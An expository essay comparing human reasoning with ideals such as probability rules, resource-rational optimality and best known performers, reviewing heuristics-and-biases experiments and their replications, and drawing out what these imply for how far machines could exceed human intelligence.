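# How far human thinking and research institutions fall short of what is possible, and what this implies for machine improvement

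## What it means to fall short, and why it matters for machines

Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists, economists and statisticians have compared human thinking with various ideals and often found it lacking. Subjects in experiments break the rules of probability in predictable ways. In several professions a simple formula predicts better than an experienced practitioner. More recently, scientists who repeated published studies failed to reproduce many of the results. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this as evidence that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, since the human level looks easy to improve on. Others reply that people already do nearly as well as limited time, energy and information allow, or that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much.

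A claim that people fall short is incomplete without a standard to measure them against. The *yardstick* is that standard, and the *shortfall* is the distance between it and actual performance. *Headroom* is how much better than the best humans a machine could become at a task. If most people get a calculation wrong that any trained statistician gets right, their shortfall is large, but their mistakes are not evidence of headroom, because the best humans do not make them.

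### Where the question came from

The American social scientist Herbert Simon ran into the problem in the playgrounds of Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department managed the playgrounds jointly. Their heads seemed to agree on aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook solution was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in each. They could not do this, as Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture in economics, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. One of them thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other thought of it as a place where children play with adult help.

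In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a theory for choosers of this kind. Economists usually assumed an "economic man" who knows his options, ranks every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon wanted a model that a creature with limited information and computing capacity could carry out. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting a level that counts as good enough and ending the search once an option reaches it. A homeowner who sets a minimum selling price of $15,000 and takes the first offer at or above it is satisficing. Simon tried a related method on two chess positions. Eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he searched only for lines that led to clearly won positions. He soon named the approach *bounded rationality*.

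Simon wrote that people's shortcuts "may not be the best", even for a creature with the same computing capacity, so people might do better with the brains they already have. He saw machines as limited too, and his Nobel lecture refers to the "limited computational powers of men and computers". He also viewed large organisations as machinery for coping with the limits of individual minds, so the performance of institutions is part of the same subject.

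The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, shared Simon's interest in how much effort thinking takes, but he is better known for his writing about machines. Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the potential of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with the potential of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a machine with the potential of a baby Newton. They could then teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor.

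Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He was answering, among others, B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence when people can make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be poor value for money, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He thought machines might have an advantage in reliability, since neurons fail and the brain presumably spends part of its capacity on redundancy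 to compensate, some of which a machine made of dependable parts could do without. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's argument assumes that the human level of intelligence is nothing special, so a builder who reaches it can go well past it for a modest extra sum. He guessed that doubling the budget would be enough. The argument does not rest on human error, but evidence about how well people think still matters to it, because doubling the budget would achieve little if people were already close to the limit of what is possible.

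Later writers framed the question in quantitative terms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning whether the gains shrink, hold steady or compound when a system uses its own thinking to improve how it thinks. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) separated the question of how much more capable than humans machines could become from the question of how easily they could get there. In a revised version of the paper, Sotala states the first question more precisely, asking how much better than humans a machine could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best further its goals.

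### Five yardsticks

A chess amateur with ten seconds to move may make no logical error, use the time about as well as anyone could, and still lose to any master. Whether the amateur has fallen short depends on the standard, and writers on human and machine intelligence use at least five.

**The rules of logic and probability.** Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 40% chance and a dry day a 70% chance has made a mistake, because the two figures must add up to 100%. These rules are useful as a standard because a researcher can detect a violation without waiting for the outcome. But beliefs can follow the rules and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes standards of coherence from standards of accuracy and notes that meeting one can get in the way of meeting the other.

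Full compliance is also impossible, because the theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers consider complete consistency the wrong standard for creatures who can never check all their beliefs against one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a standard need not also serve as advice. The axioms of arithmetic determine which sums are right, even though nobody teaches children to add by reciting them. That seems a good defence of using the rules to define error. But a machine's time and memory are also finite, so the defence gives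 no reason to expect a machine to satisfy the rules completely.

**The best use of limited resources.** A person is *resource-rational* if no other way of using the same time, information and computation would do better on average. By this standard, Savage's bettor does nothing wrong by guessing instead of doing the computation. The economist Kenneth Arrow even called boundedly rational procedures fully optimal once the resources that computation uses are taken into account. Simon doubted that people's shortcuts are resource-rational. Experiments can test whether they are, provided the researcher can independently establish what resources people have and how much of them each strategy uses. Otherwise, almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal by assuming suitable values for these.

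**Physical limits.** Every possible computer, biological or electronic, must obey thermodynamics. Under Landauer's principle (1961), an operation that a machine cannot logically undo, such as erasing a bit, gives off at least a certain amount of heat. Such limits apply to operations and not to judgement, so a device could run at the thermodynamic minimum and still produce meaningless results.

**Perfect play or a proven answer.** Simon observed that every chess position is objectively won, lost or drawn, whether or not the players can tell. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so a player who loses a won position must have made a mistake. A mathematical question with a proven answer also provides an objective standard. But an exhaustive calculation of chess would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe, so researchers grading a whole game have to use a much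 stronger player as a stand-in for perfect play.

**The best performer known** may be a person, a team, a formula or a program. Unlike complete consistency, this standard has demonstrably been reached, so the distance to it is a minimum estimate of the room for improvement. The standard rises whenever a better performer turns up. If the best performer is human, the distance measures how much people differ, not the headroom above the best of them. If it is a machine, its lead over the best people is headroom that engineers have already turned into performance.

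### A worked example

Forecasting shows how a badly chosen yardstick can mislead. The usual measure of a probability forecast comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau after more than half a century in which meteorologists had failed to agree on a scale for good forecasts. In the form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and what happened, $x$ (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over $n$ forecasts:

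$$B = \frac{(q_1 - x_1)^2 + (q_2 - x_2)^2 + \dots + (q_n - x_n)^2}{n}$$

Lower is better, and zero would take a forecaster who is always certain and always right.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the best possible forecaster says 70%. Seven times in ten the event happens, the gap is 0.3 and its square 0.09. Three times in ten it does not, the gap is 0.7 and its square 0.49. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who rounds up to certainty and says 100% does worse than the ignoramus, at 0.30. In general, for an event with chance $p$ and a forecaster who says $q$,

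$$\text{expected score} = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the error the forecaster adds, and it is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. Stating the true chance therefore gives the best expected score, which is why statisticians such as Kolassa call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The other term, $p(1-p)$, is 0.21 here and is the same for every forecaster. It is the *irreducible error*, which remains for any predictor with the same data because the outcome is partly random or depends on things nobody observed.

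So the best forecaster's score is far from zero, barely better than a blind guesser's, and impossible to improve. Anyone who took zero as the yardstick would see a great deal of headroom where none exists. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) offers a more sensible measure, *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement that a predictor has achieved:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive baseline} - \text{error of the predictor}}{\text{error of a naive baseline} - \text{irreducible error}}$$

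In the example, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, which improves on the guesser's 0.25 by 0.03. The largest possible improvement is 0.04, so the forecast is 75% complete even though its score is close to the guesser's. Raw accuracy can mislead in the same way across whole fields. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) contrasts stock prices, where past prices are a small part of what moves the market, with the planets, whose motions follow closely from things astronomers can measure. A mediocre score may be near the limit for stocks but would be far short of it for planets.

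Error is irreducible only relative to a given set of data. Suppose the 70% event actually has a 95% chance on half of all occasions and a 45% chance on the other half, and an instrument can tell them apart. A forecaster with the instrument can expect a score of 0.1475, well below the supposed floor of 0.21. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes this point in criticizing loose use of the word "irreducible" and adds that nobody can measure the ultimate limit to prediction. In practice, researchers don't know the true probability either, so they often have to estimate the floor from the best predictor built so far, and a better predictor may later show that they set it too high.

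Different authors may also report Brier scores on different scales. Sotala, for instance, uses a scale from 0 to 2 on which random guessing scores 0.5, double its score on the scale used here.

### From human faults to machine headroom

The inference from human error to better machines has four steps:

1. People miss some yardstick.
2. Some physical system could come closer to it than the best people do.
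3. The cause of the human fault is absent from machines, or engineers can remove it.
4. Closing the gap changes real outcomes.

Later sections test these steps against the evidence. Machines could have room to outperform people even if human thinking had no faults. A person might make perfect use of a brain's speed and memory, and a machine with a thousand times as much of both might still do far better. Evidence that people are more rational than psychologists once believed would therefore weaken the argument from human faults, but it would not refute the conclusion that machines can do better.

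Whether a physical system could do better depends heavily on the standard used. No machine will ever check all its beliefs for consistency, and no machine with the same data will beat 0.21 in the forecasting example. But Sotala points out that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean humans are anywhere near them.

Whether a machine shares a human shortcoming depends on the cause. If a doctor's judgement gets worse towards the end of a night shift because of fatigue, a machine does not have that problem. If the judgement is poor because hospital records omit what happened to patients after they went home, a machine that learns from those records will lack the same information. Some shortcuts in reasoning are due to finite computing power, so a bigger computer can take fewer of them but still has to take some.

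The Milwaukee managers are a useful case for real outcomes. They were held up because they had no figures connecting spending to results and did not agree on what a playground was. A cleverer adviser could have done their arithmetic quickly, but could have helped only by collecting those figures or persuading the two managers to agree on a purpose, and fast calculation contributes little to either.

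## Laboratory experiments on reasoning errors

In the early 1970s the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began writing short problems that have a definite answer in probability theory and a more tempting wrong one. They wanted to know which mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, people use to judge what is likely, and they studied errors for clues, much as vision scientists study optical illusions to learn how vision works. Other psychologists added tests of logic and self-assessment. These experiments are the best-known evidence that people break the rules of logic and probability.

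### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

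Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were answering an easier question, which was how well each statement fits the sort of person Linda seems to be. When one group ranked eight statements about Linda by resemblance and others ranked them by probability, the two sets of average ranks were almost identical. The size of the effect surprised Tversky and Kahneman, and they tried several ways to eliminate it.

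| What subjects did | Subjects | Share who erred |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rated each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rated them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
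| Rated each statement, having taken several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

Misreading could account for just under a third of the errors, so most need another explanation. Readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. The "whether or not" wording should prevent that reading, and it lowered the error rate on the rating scale from 82% to 57%.

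Knowing the subject matter did not help. Tversky and Kahneman described patients to 103 hospital doctors in the Boston area and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, a condition in which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is unusual. Most of the doctors ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than paralysis alone. Across five such cases, an average of 91% made this error. Nearly all said afterwards that they had read the question as intended. Another 24 doctors seemed surprised and dismayed when shown their own mistakes, and did not defend them.

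### A positive test

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School to consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes back positive for 5% of the people who do not have it. They asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease.

Take 1,000 people. One is ill, and suppose that the test detects the illness. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, test positive as well. That makes 51 positive results, only one of them from a person who is ill, so the chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

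$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

The question omits how often the test detects the disease, and the 1 in the formula means that it always does. If the test detected only half of the cases, the answer would be about 1%, so the omission is not a good reason for a high estimate.

Eleven of the 60 gave the right answer. In 2014 another team repeated the question with 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The most common answer, given by 27 of the 61, was 95%, according to a passage from the study quoted in *medicines uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015). That is almost fifty times the right answer. People who say 95% have presumably subtracted the 5% from 100% and ignored how rare the disease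 is, a mistake psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

### Four cards, and a bat and a ball

In the 1960s, the English psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic test using four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people pick the A alone or the A and the 4. The right choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would disprove the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. Typically about one person in ten gets it right.

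The selection task is among the most heavily studied puzzles in psychology. *The Wason Selection Task*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), confirms that people tend to overlook a card that could falsify the rule, and counts 15 rival theories of why they do so. A later version covers 228 experiments. Its explanation, according to *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018), is that intuition leads people to cards that match the rule, while deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples.

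*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a three-question test based on the same conflict between a quick answer and a considered one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents. Another question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in area every day and covers a lake in 48 days, so how long did it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days.

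Of 3,428 people, mostly American university students, 17% got all three problems right and 33% got none right. The arithmetic is not the main obstacle. Frederick found that people do much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents, where the arithmetic is more awkward but no wrong answer comes to mind immediately.

### Anchoring and overconfidence

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's early experiments, published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. This pull towards an irrelevant starting number is called *anchoring*. The gap between the groups is evidence of error, because a meaningless number should not affect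 the estimates. But it is impossible to tell what share of the subjects erred, since any one of them might have said 45% anyway.

One form of overconfidence is being too sure of one's estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. About 20 of every 1,000 ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 of the 1,000 they collected did. Another form is ranking oneself too high. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans 42 questions testing knowledge and reasoning. On average, people expected to score two points more than their own estimate of the average score.

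The same people also overestimated their scores by about 12 points, but that figure may be too large. Nobody scored above 9 on a 20-question part of the test, which is odd for a sample that large and may mean that part was marked incorrectly.

Frederick's respondents also thought the bat-and-ball problem was much easier than it was, especially if they got it wrong. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62%.

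### Which effects held up

Many published findings in psychology have not held up under *replication*, or testing again with new data, so findings on reasoning errors need checking too. The first large attempt was the Many Labs project, in which Klein, Ratliff and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

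The anchoring effect was larger than in the original study, with *d* ranging from 1.17 to 2.42 on four questions, such as how tall Mount Everest is, compared with 0.93 originally. The comparison is rough because the designs differed.

In replication, the framing effect shrank by about half, from 1.13 to 0.60. People in that experiment choose between two programmes against a disease that will otherwise kill 600, and they gamble more readily when the options are described by how many will die rather than how many will be saved. The gambler's fallacy (here, assuming that a man who has just rolled three sixes must have been rolling for some time) and the tendency to honour sunk costs both held at roughly their original size. The two clear failures, which had little to do with reasoning, were claims that a glimpse of a flag or of banknotes shifts people's political attitudes.

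Later projects had more mixed results. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen held up, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15, but the list mixed reasoning errors with other topics in social and cognitive psychology. A project at the University of Hong Kong concentrated more on judgement. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) reports that the project had 23 successes, 3 partial successes, 6 unclear results and 7 likely failures by 2019. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers a later batch from the same team, which also included social psychology. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while researchers betting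 on the results had expected about 70% to do so.

A well-known finding about judgement has perhaps a 60% chance of replicating, which is a reason to distrust long lists of biases. The famous biases replicate more reliably. When Toubia and colleagues reran 16 experiments, nearly all gave the same results as the original studies, including those on the Linda problem, anchoring, framing and sunk costs.

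The one outright failure to replicate was a 1973 result from Kahneman and Tversky. They had asked people how likely it was that a man was an engineer, given a short description of him. The estimates were about the same whether the man came from a group with 30 engineers in 100 or one with 70. In 2025 the group's make-up did affect the estimates. The claim that people ignore base rates entirely now looks too strong, though the new result doesn't show that people give base rates enough weight, and the task is different from the medical problem.

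### Asking in a different way

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many of these errors come from how experimenters pose the problems. He points out that for most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one after another, not from percentages. In 1995 he and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of the medical kind. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts of people (so many in 1,000 are ill, so many of the others test positive).

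Much of the gain comes from simpler arithmetic. Someone given the counts only has to divide 1 by 51, because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, whereas someone given percentages has to apply Bayes' rule. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that the same change of format also helps language models.

Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar themselves. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made the same error. Asking first how many of the men were over 55 reduced that to 11%.

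Wason's task also becomes easier in a different setting. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers enforcing the rule that everyone drinking beer in a bar must be over the legal age, and to choose which customers to check. According to Nautilus, about 75% correctly chose the beer drinker and the underage customer. The logical form is the same as in the card version, but the officer takes the rule as given and looks for people breaking it, while Wason's subjects have to find out whether the rule is true. The result therefore shows that people can search for violations, but not whether they know to do so when testing a claim.

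Discussion helps even with the abstract version. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave a Wason task to 143 students. Of those working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Many groups must have worked the answer out by arguing, because if 9% of individuals can solve the task, only about 40% of groups that size would include someone who could solve it alone.

The best human performer may be a group, since scientists, juries and engineering teams argue before they decide. Comparing a machine with students who reason alone will therefore overstate how much the machine could add.

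### Whose mistake is it?

Some critics go further and say that the psychologists are judging people by the wrong standard. Larson (2025) argues in *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy* that strict probability suits games such as poker, which have known rules and a well-defined best result, but that the psychologists use the Linda problem to impose it on people who are reasoning sensibly about an open-ended world. A related defence is that the errors are a side effect of using limited time and attention well.

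Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared people to test two explanations for these errors. If the errors were random slips, someone who erred on one problem should be no more likely than anyone else to err on the next. If the experimenters were judging answers by the wrong rule, abler people should have no special tendency to follow it. In studies that Stanovich and West brought together in 2000, people who erred on one task tended to err on others, and on many of the tasks students with higher university admission scores gave the textbook answer more often.

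This is good evidence that the errors are not random slips, but weaker evidence that the rules are right, since able students may just be better at guessing what an examiner wants. I would not rely on it much for the Linda problem or the medical test anyway, because the correct answer follows from arithmetic once the question is clear.

Differences between people also bear on headroom, because an error is evidence of headroom only if the ablest people make it too. In Frederick's data, 48% of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got all three questions right, against 5% at the University of Toledo. High ability protects people less when nothing in the question hints at a trap. Stanovich and West reported in 2008 that anchoring, framing and sunk-cost effects were largely unrelated to admission scores when each person saw only one version of a problem. Tversky and Kahneman had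 found a similar pattern with the Linda problem. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, against 89% of novices. Only 36% of the social-science graduate students made it, but they had just the two statements to compare.

One explanation is that able people often don't bother to check their first answer. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* calls this miserly processing and argues that the bat-and-ball questions measure it, unlike intelligence tests. If so, part of the shortfall comes from how people use their brains, and better habits would reduce it.

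### What training achieves

Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single session could create such habits. Their subjects either played a computer game that gave them feedback on their own biases or watched an instructional video. One experiment covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that others think as you do. Another covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what you already believe) and two errors in judging oneself and other people. The games cut measured bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos cut it by about 19% at both points.

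The tests resembled the training, so the students might only have learned to spot that kind of question. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave the training to 290 graduate students on professional courses, some before and some after a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The students were not told that the case and the training were connected. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the case's opening hypothesis. The study covered one classroom decision, and the course timetable rather than random assignment determined who trained first, but the result suggests that the lesson can carry over to a problem that does not look like a test.

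About an hour of teaching reduced the error by a quarter or a third, so it is not a fixed limit of the brain. But most of the measured bias remained, and these studies do not show whether longer training would remove it.

### Outside the laboratory

Psychologists choose problems that people tend to get wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often people make mistakes in ordinary life. If 85% of viewers misjudge the lengths in an optical illusion, it does not follow that people misjudge 85% of the lengths they see. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that their own problems, which they had designed to produce conjunction errors, give no unbiased estimate of how common those errors are. Such an estimate would require a representative sample of the judgements people make at work and at home.

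People may make fewer reasoning errors in everyday life than in experiments, because they often have something at stake and can consult others. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) reports that subjects paid a little for correct answers to the Linda problem made far fewer errors than subjects in the original study, and fewer still when they could consult one another. A doctor who overestimates the significance of a positive test result will also often order a second test before treating the patient, which limits the harm.

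But errors that a laboratory would expose can also go unnoticed in everyday life. A doctor or a judge usually considers one possibility at a time and never makes the comparison that would reveal a contradiction. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman recreated this situation with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

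This violates the rules of probability by a large factor, more than three. How much the error matters depends on what the forecast is for. Neither event happened, so both forecasts are almost perfect on the Brier score, with penalties of about 0.000002 and 0.00002. But an insurer who set premiums from the same two figures would charge more than three times as much for the less likely event as for the more likely one.

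## People compared with the best use of limited time and information

Someone who checked every judgement would make fewer mistakes but get much less done, so some of the errors that psychologists find may be worth accepting. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) bases a method on this idea. It works out which procedure a given brain should use, taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes, and then compares people with that procedure.

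### A price on thinking

The standard comes from computer science, where researchers such as Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell wanted to design good programs for slow machines in a world that does not wait. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Unlike complete consistency, this is a standard that some program always meets. For a single judgement, Lieder and Griffiths define the best procedure $h^*$ as

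$$h^* = \underset{h \in H_B}{\arg\max}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big]\Big)$$

- $B$ is the brain and $H_B$ the set of procedures it can carry out. Counting and remembering may be available to it when applying Bayes' rule is not.
- $s_0$ is the starting point, meaning what the person observes and already believes, and $E$ is the environment.
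- $u(\text{result})$ is the value of the judgement or decision that the procedure leads to.
- The cost depends on the time $t_h$ that the procedure takes, the mental resources $\rho$ that it ties up, and $\lambda$, the value of those resources in other uses.
- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen.

Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, experience or other people have already supplied a good procedure, so a person only has to carry it out, not solve this equation in their head. Because the formula uses averages, one foolish choice does not prove that the procedure behind it was bad.

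### How long to think about a simple choice

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues applied this reasoning to choices between two options. For example, a driver might have to choose between a bridge and a tunnel to reach the airport. Everything she knows, taken together, implies a 0.7 probability that the bridge is faster, but she has no direct access to that number. She can only imagine how the traffic might be today, and each imagined case, or *sample*, has a 70% chance of favouring the bridge.

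If she acts on one sample, she takes the bridge with probability 0.7 and is then right with probability 0.7. Otherwise she takes the tunnel and is right with probability 0.3. Her overall chance of being right is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

If she imagines three cases and goes with the majority, the majority favours the bridge with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$, and her chance of being right is

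$$0.784 \times 0.7 + 0.216 \times 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

With unlimited thought she would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Given what she knows, she could not avoid being wrong the other 30% of the time.

Now suppose she faces a long series of such choices, each worth $1 if she gets it right. Carrying out a choice takes ten seconds, and imagining a case takes one.

| Samples per choice | Share right | Choices per hour | Hourly earnings if errors are free | Hourly earnings if each error costs $1 |
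|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 360 | $180 | $0 |
| 1 | 58% | 327 | $190 | $52 |
| 3 | 61% | 277 | $170 | $63 |
| 5 | 63% | 240 | $152 | $65 |
| 7 | 65% | 212 | $138 | $63 |

She should imagine one case before acting if errors cost nothing, and five if each error costs a dollar. Even with five, she gives up some accuracy to save time.

A real decision-maker would not know in advance how much likelier one option was to be right than the other, so Vul and colleagues averaged over every degree of uncertainty. If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, a single sample is best whenever carrying out the choice takes less than ten times as long as imagining a case. On average, the first sample raises the share of right answers from 50% to 67%, while unlimited thought would raise it only to 75%.

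If people think in this way, they should take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this using 25 earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between options that paid off at different rates. In such experiments, if an option pays off 70% of the time, people tend to choose it about 70% of the time, although they would earn more by always choosing it. Taking one sample per choice would produce the same pattern. Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from people's choices and found that it rose with the stakes (a correlation of 0.61).

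That fits the theory, although the experiments differed in other ways too. But someone who has learned which option pays more often could just keep choosing it. That would earn more and take less thought than imagining a new case each time. The effort of thinking therefore explains the driver's quick decision better than it explains this habit.

### Where people come close

Another way to test people is to compare them with an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best possible answer from the information they have. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem is if a friend quotes its fifth line.

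The ideal observer starts from how common each total $T$ is, and assumes that one is equally likely to come across the film or poem at any point. After an observed amount $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{T}\,P(T) \qquad \text{for } T \ge t$$

and the middle of that distribution is a sensible guess. The resulting rule of thumb differs from subject to subject. For films it is to add half again to the takings so far. For the life span of a young or middle-aged man it is to say about 75 whatever his age, and for a man who is already 75 it is to add a few years.

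The students' typical answers were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for film takings, film running times, poem lengths, life spans and terms in the US House of Representatives. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the ideal answers from public records, such as the takings of 5,302 films, and did not adjust the calculation to fit the students' answers. The students guessed too high for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Another 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, almost twice the true figure, and the first group's guesses fitted the calculation once it used that estimate. The students seem to have reasoned well from wrong information, which a reference book could have corrected.

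These typical answers, however, are medians of whole groups. In a reply, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) suggested that the accuracy came mostly from combining many people's guesses. If each student recalled only a couple of poems or films and guessed from those, individual guesses would be poor, but their median could still be close to the ideal. They found that two remembered examples per person were enough to account for the data. Vul and colleagues also think each student relied on very few examples, though they see this as a sensible shortcut. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a crowd knows than of how well one person predicts, and a machine could predict better than most of the students without beating their median.

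Evidence about individuals is stronger in perception. The best way to combine sight and touch is to weight each sense by its reliability:

$$w_{\text{sight}} = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{sight}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{sight}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{touch}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of a sense's error. If sight is typically off by 1 millimetre and touch by 2, sight should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 millimetres, less than with either sense alone. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. As the experimenters degraded the image, people relied more on touch, by about the amount the formula gives. People don't always weight sources this well, and *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) lists experiments in which they gave one source too much weight.

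Lieder and Griffiths report a rare measurement of how well people trade off decision quality against time. In planning experiments, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off, although their individual steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Evidently, many other steps are nearly as good as the best one.

### Where they fall short

*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviewed the evidence on perception and concluded that the field should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build detailed models of how people decide. In a later comment on Lieder and Griffiths, Rahnev wrote that people usually miss the optimum even in the simplest laboratory tasks. They seem to fall further short when they have more options. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reported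 four experiments with more than two alternatives and found that most of the sensory information was lost before it could influence the decision.

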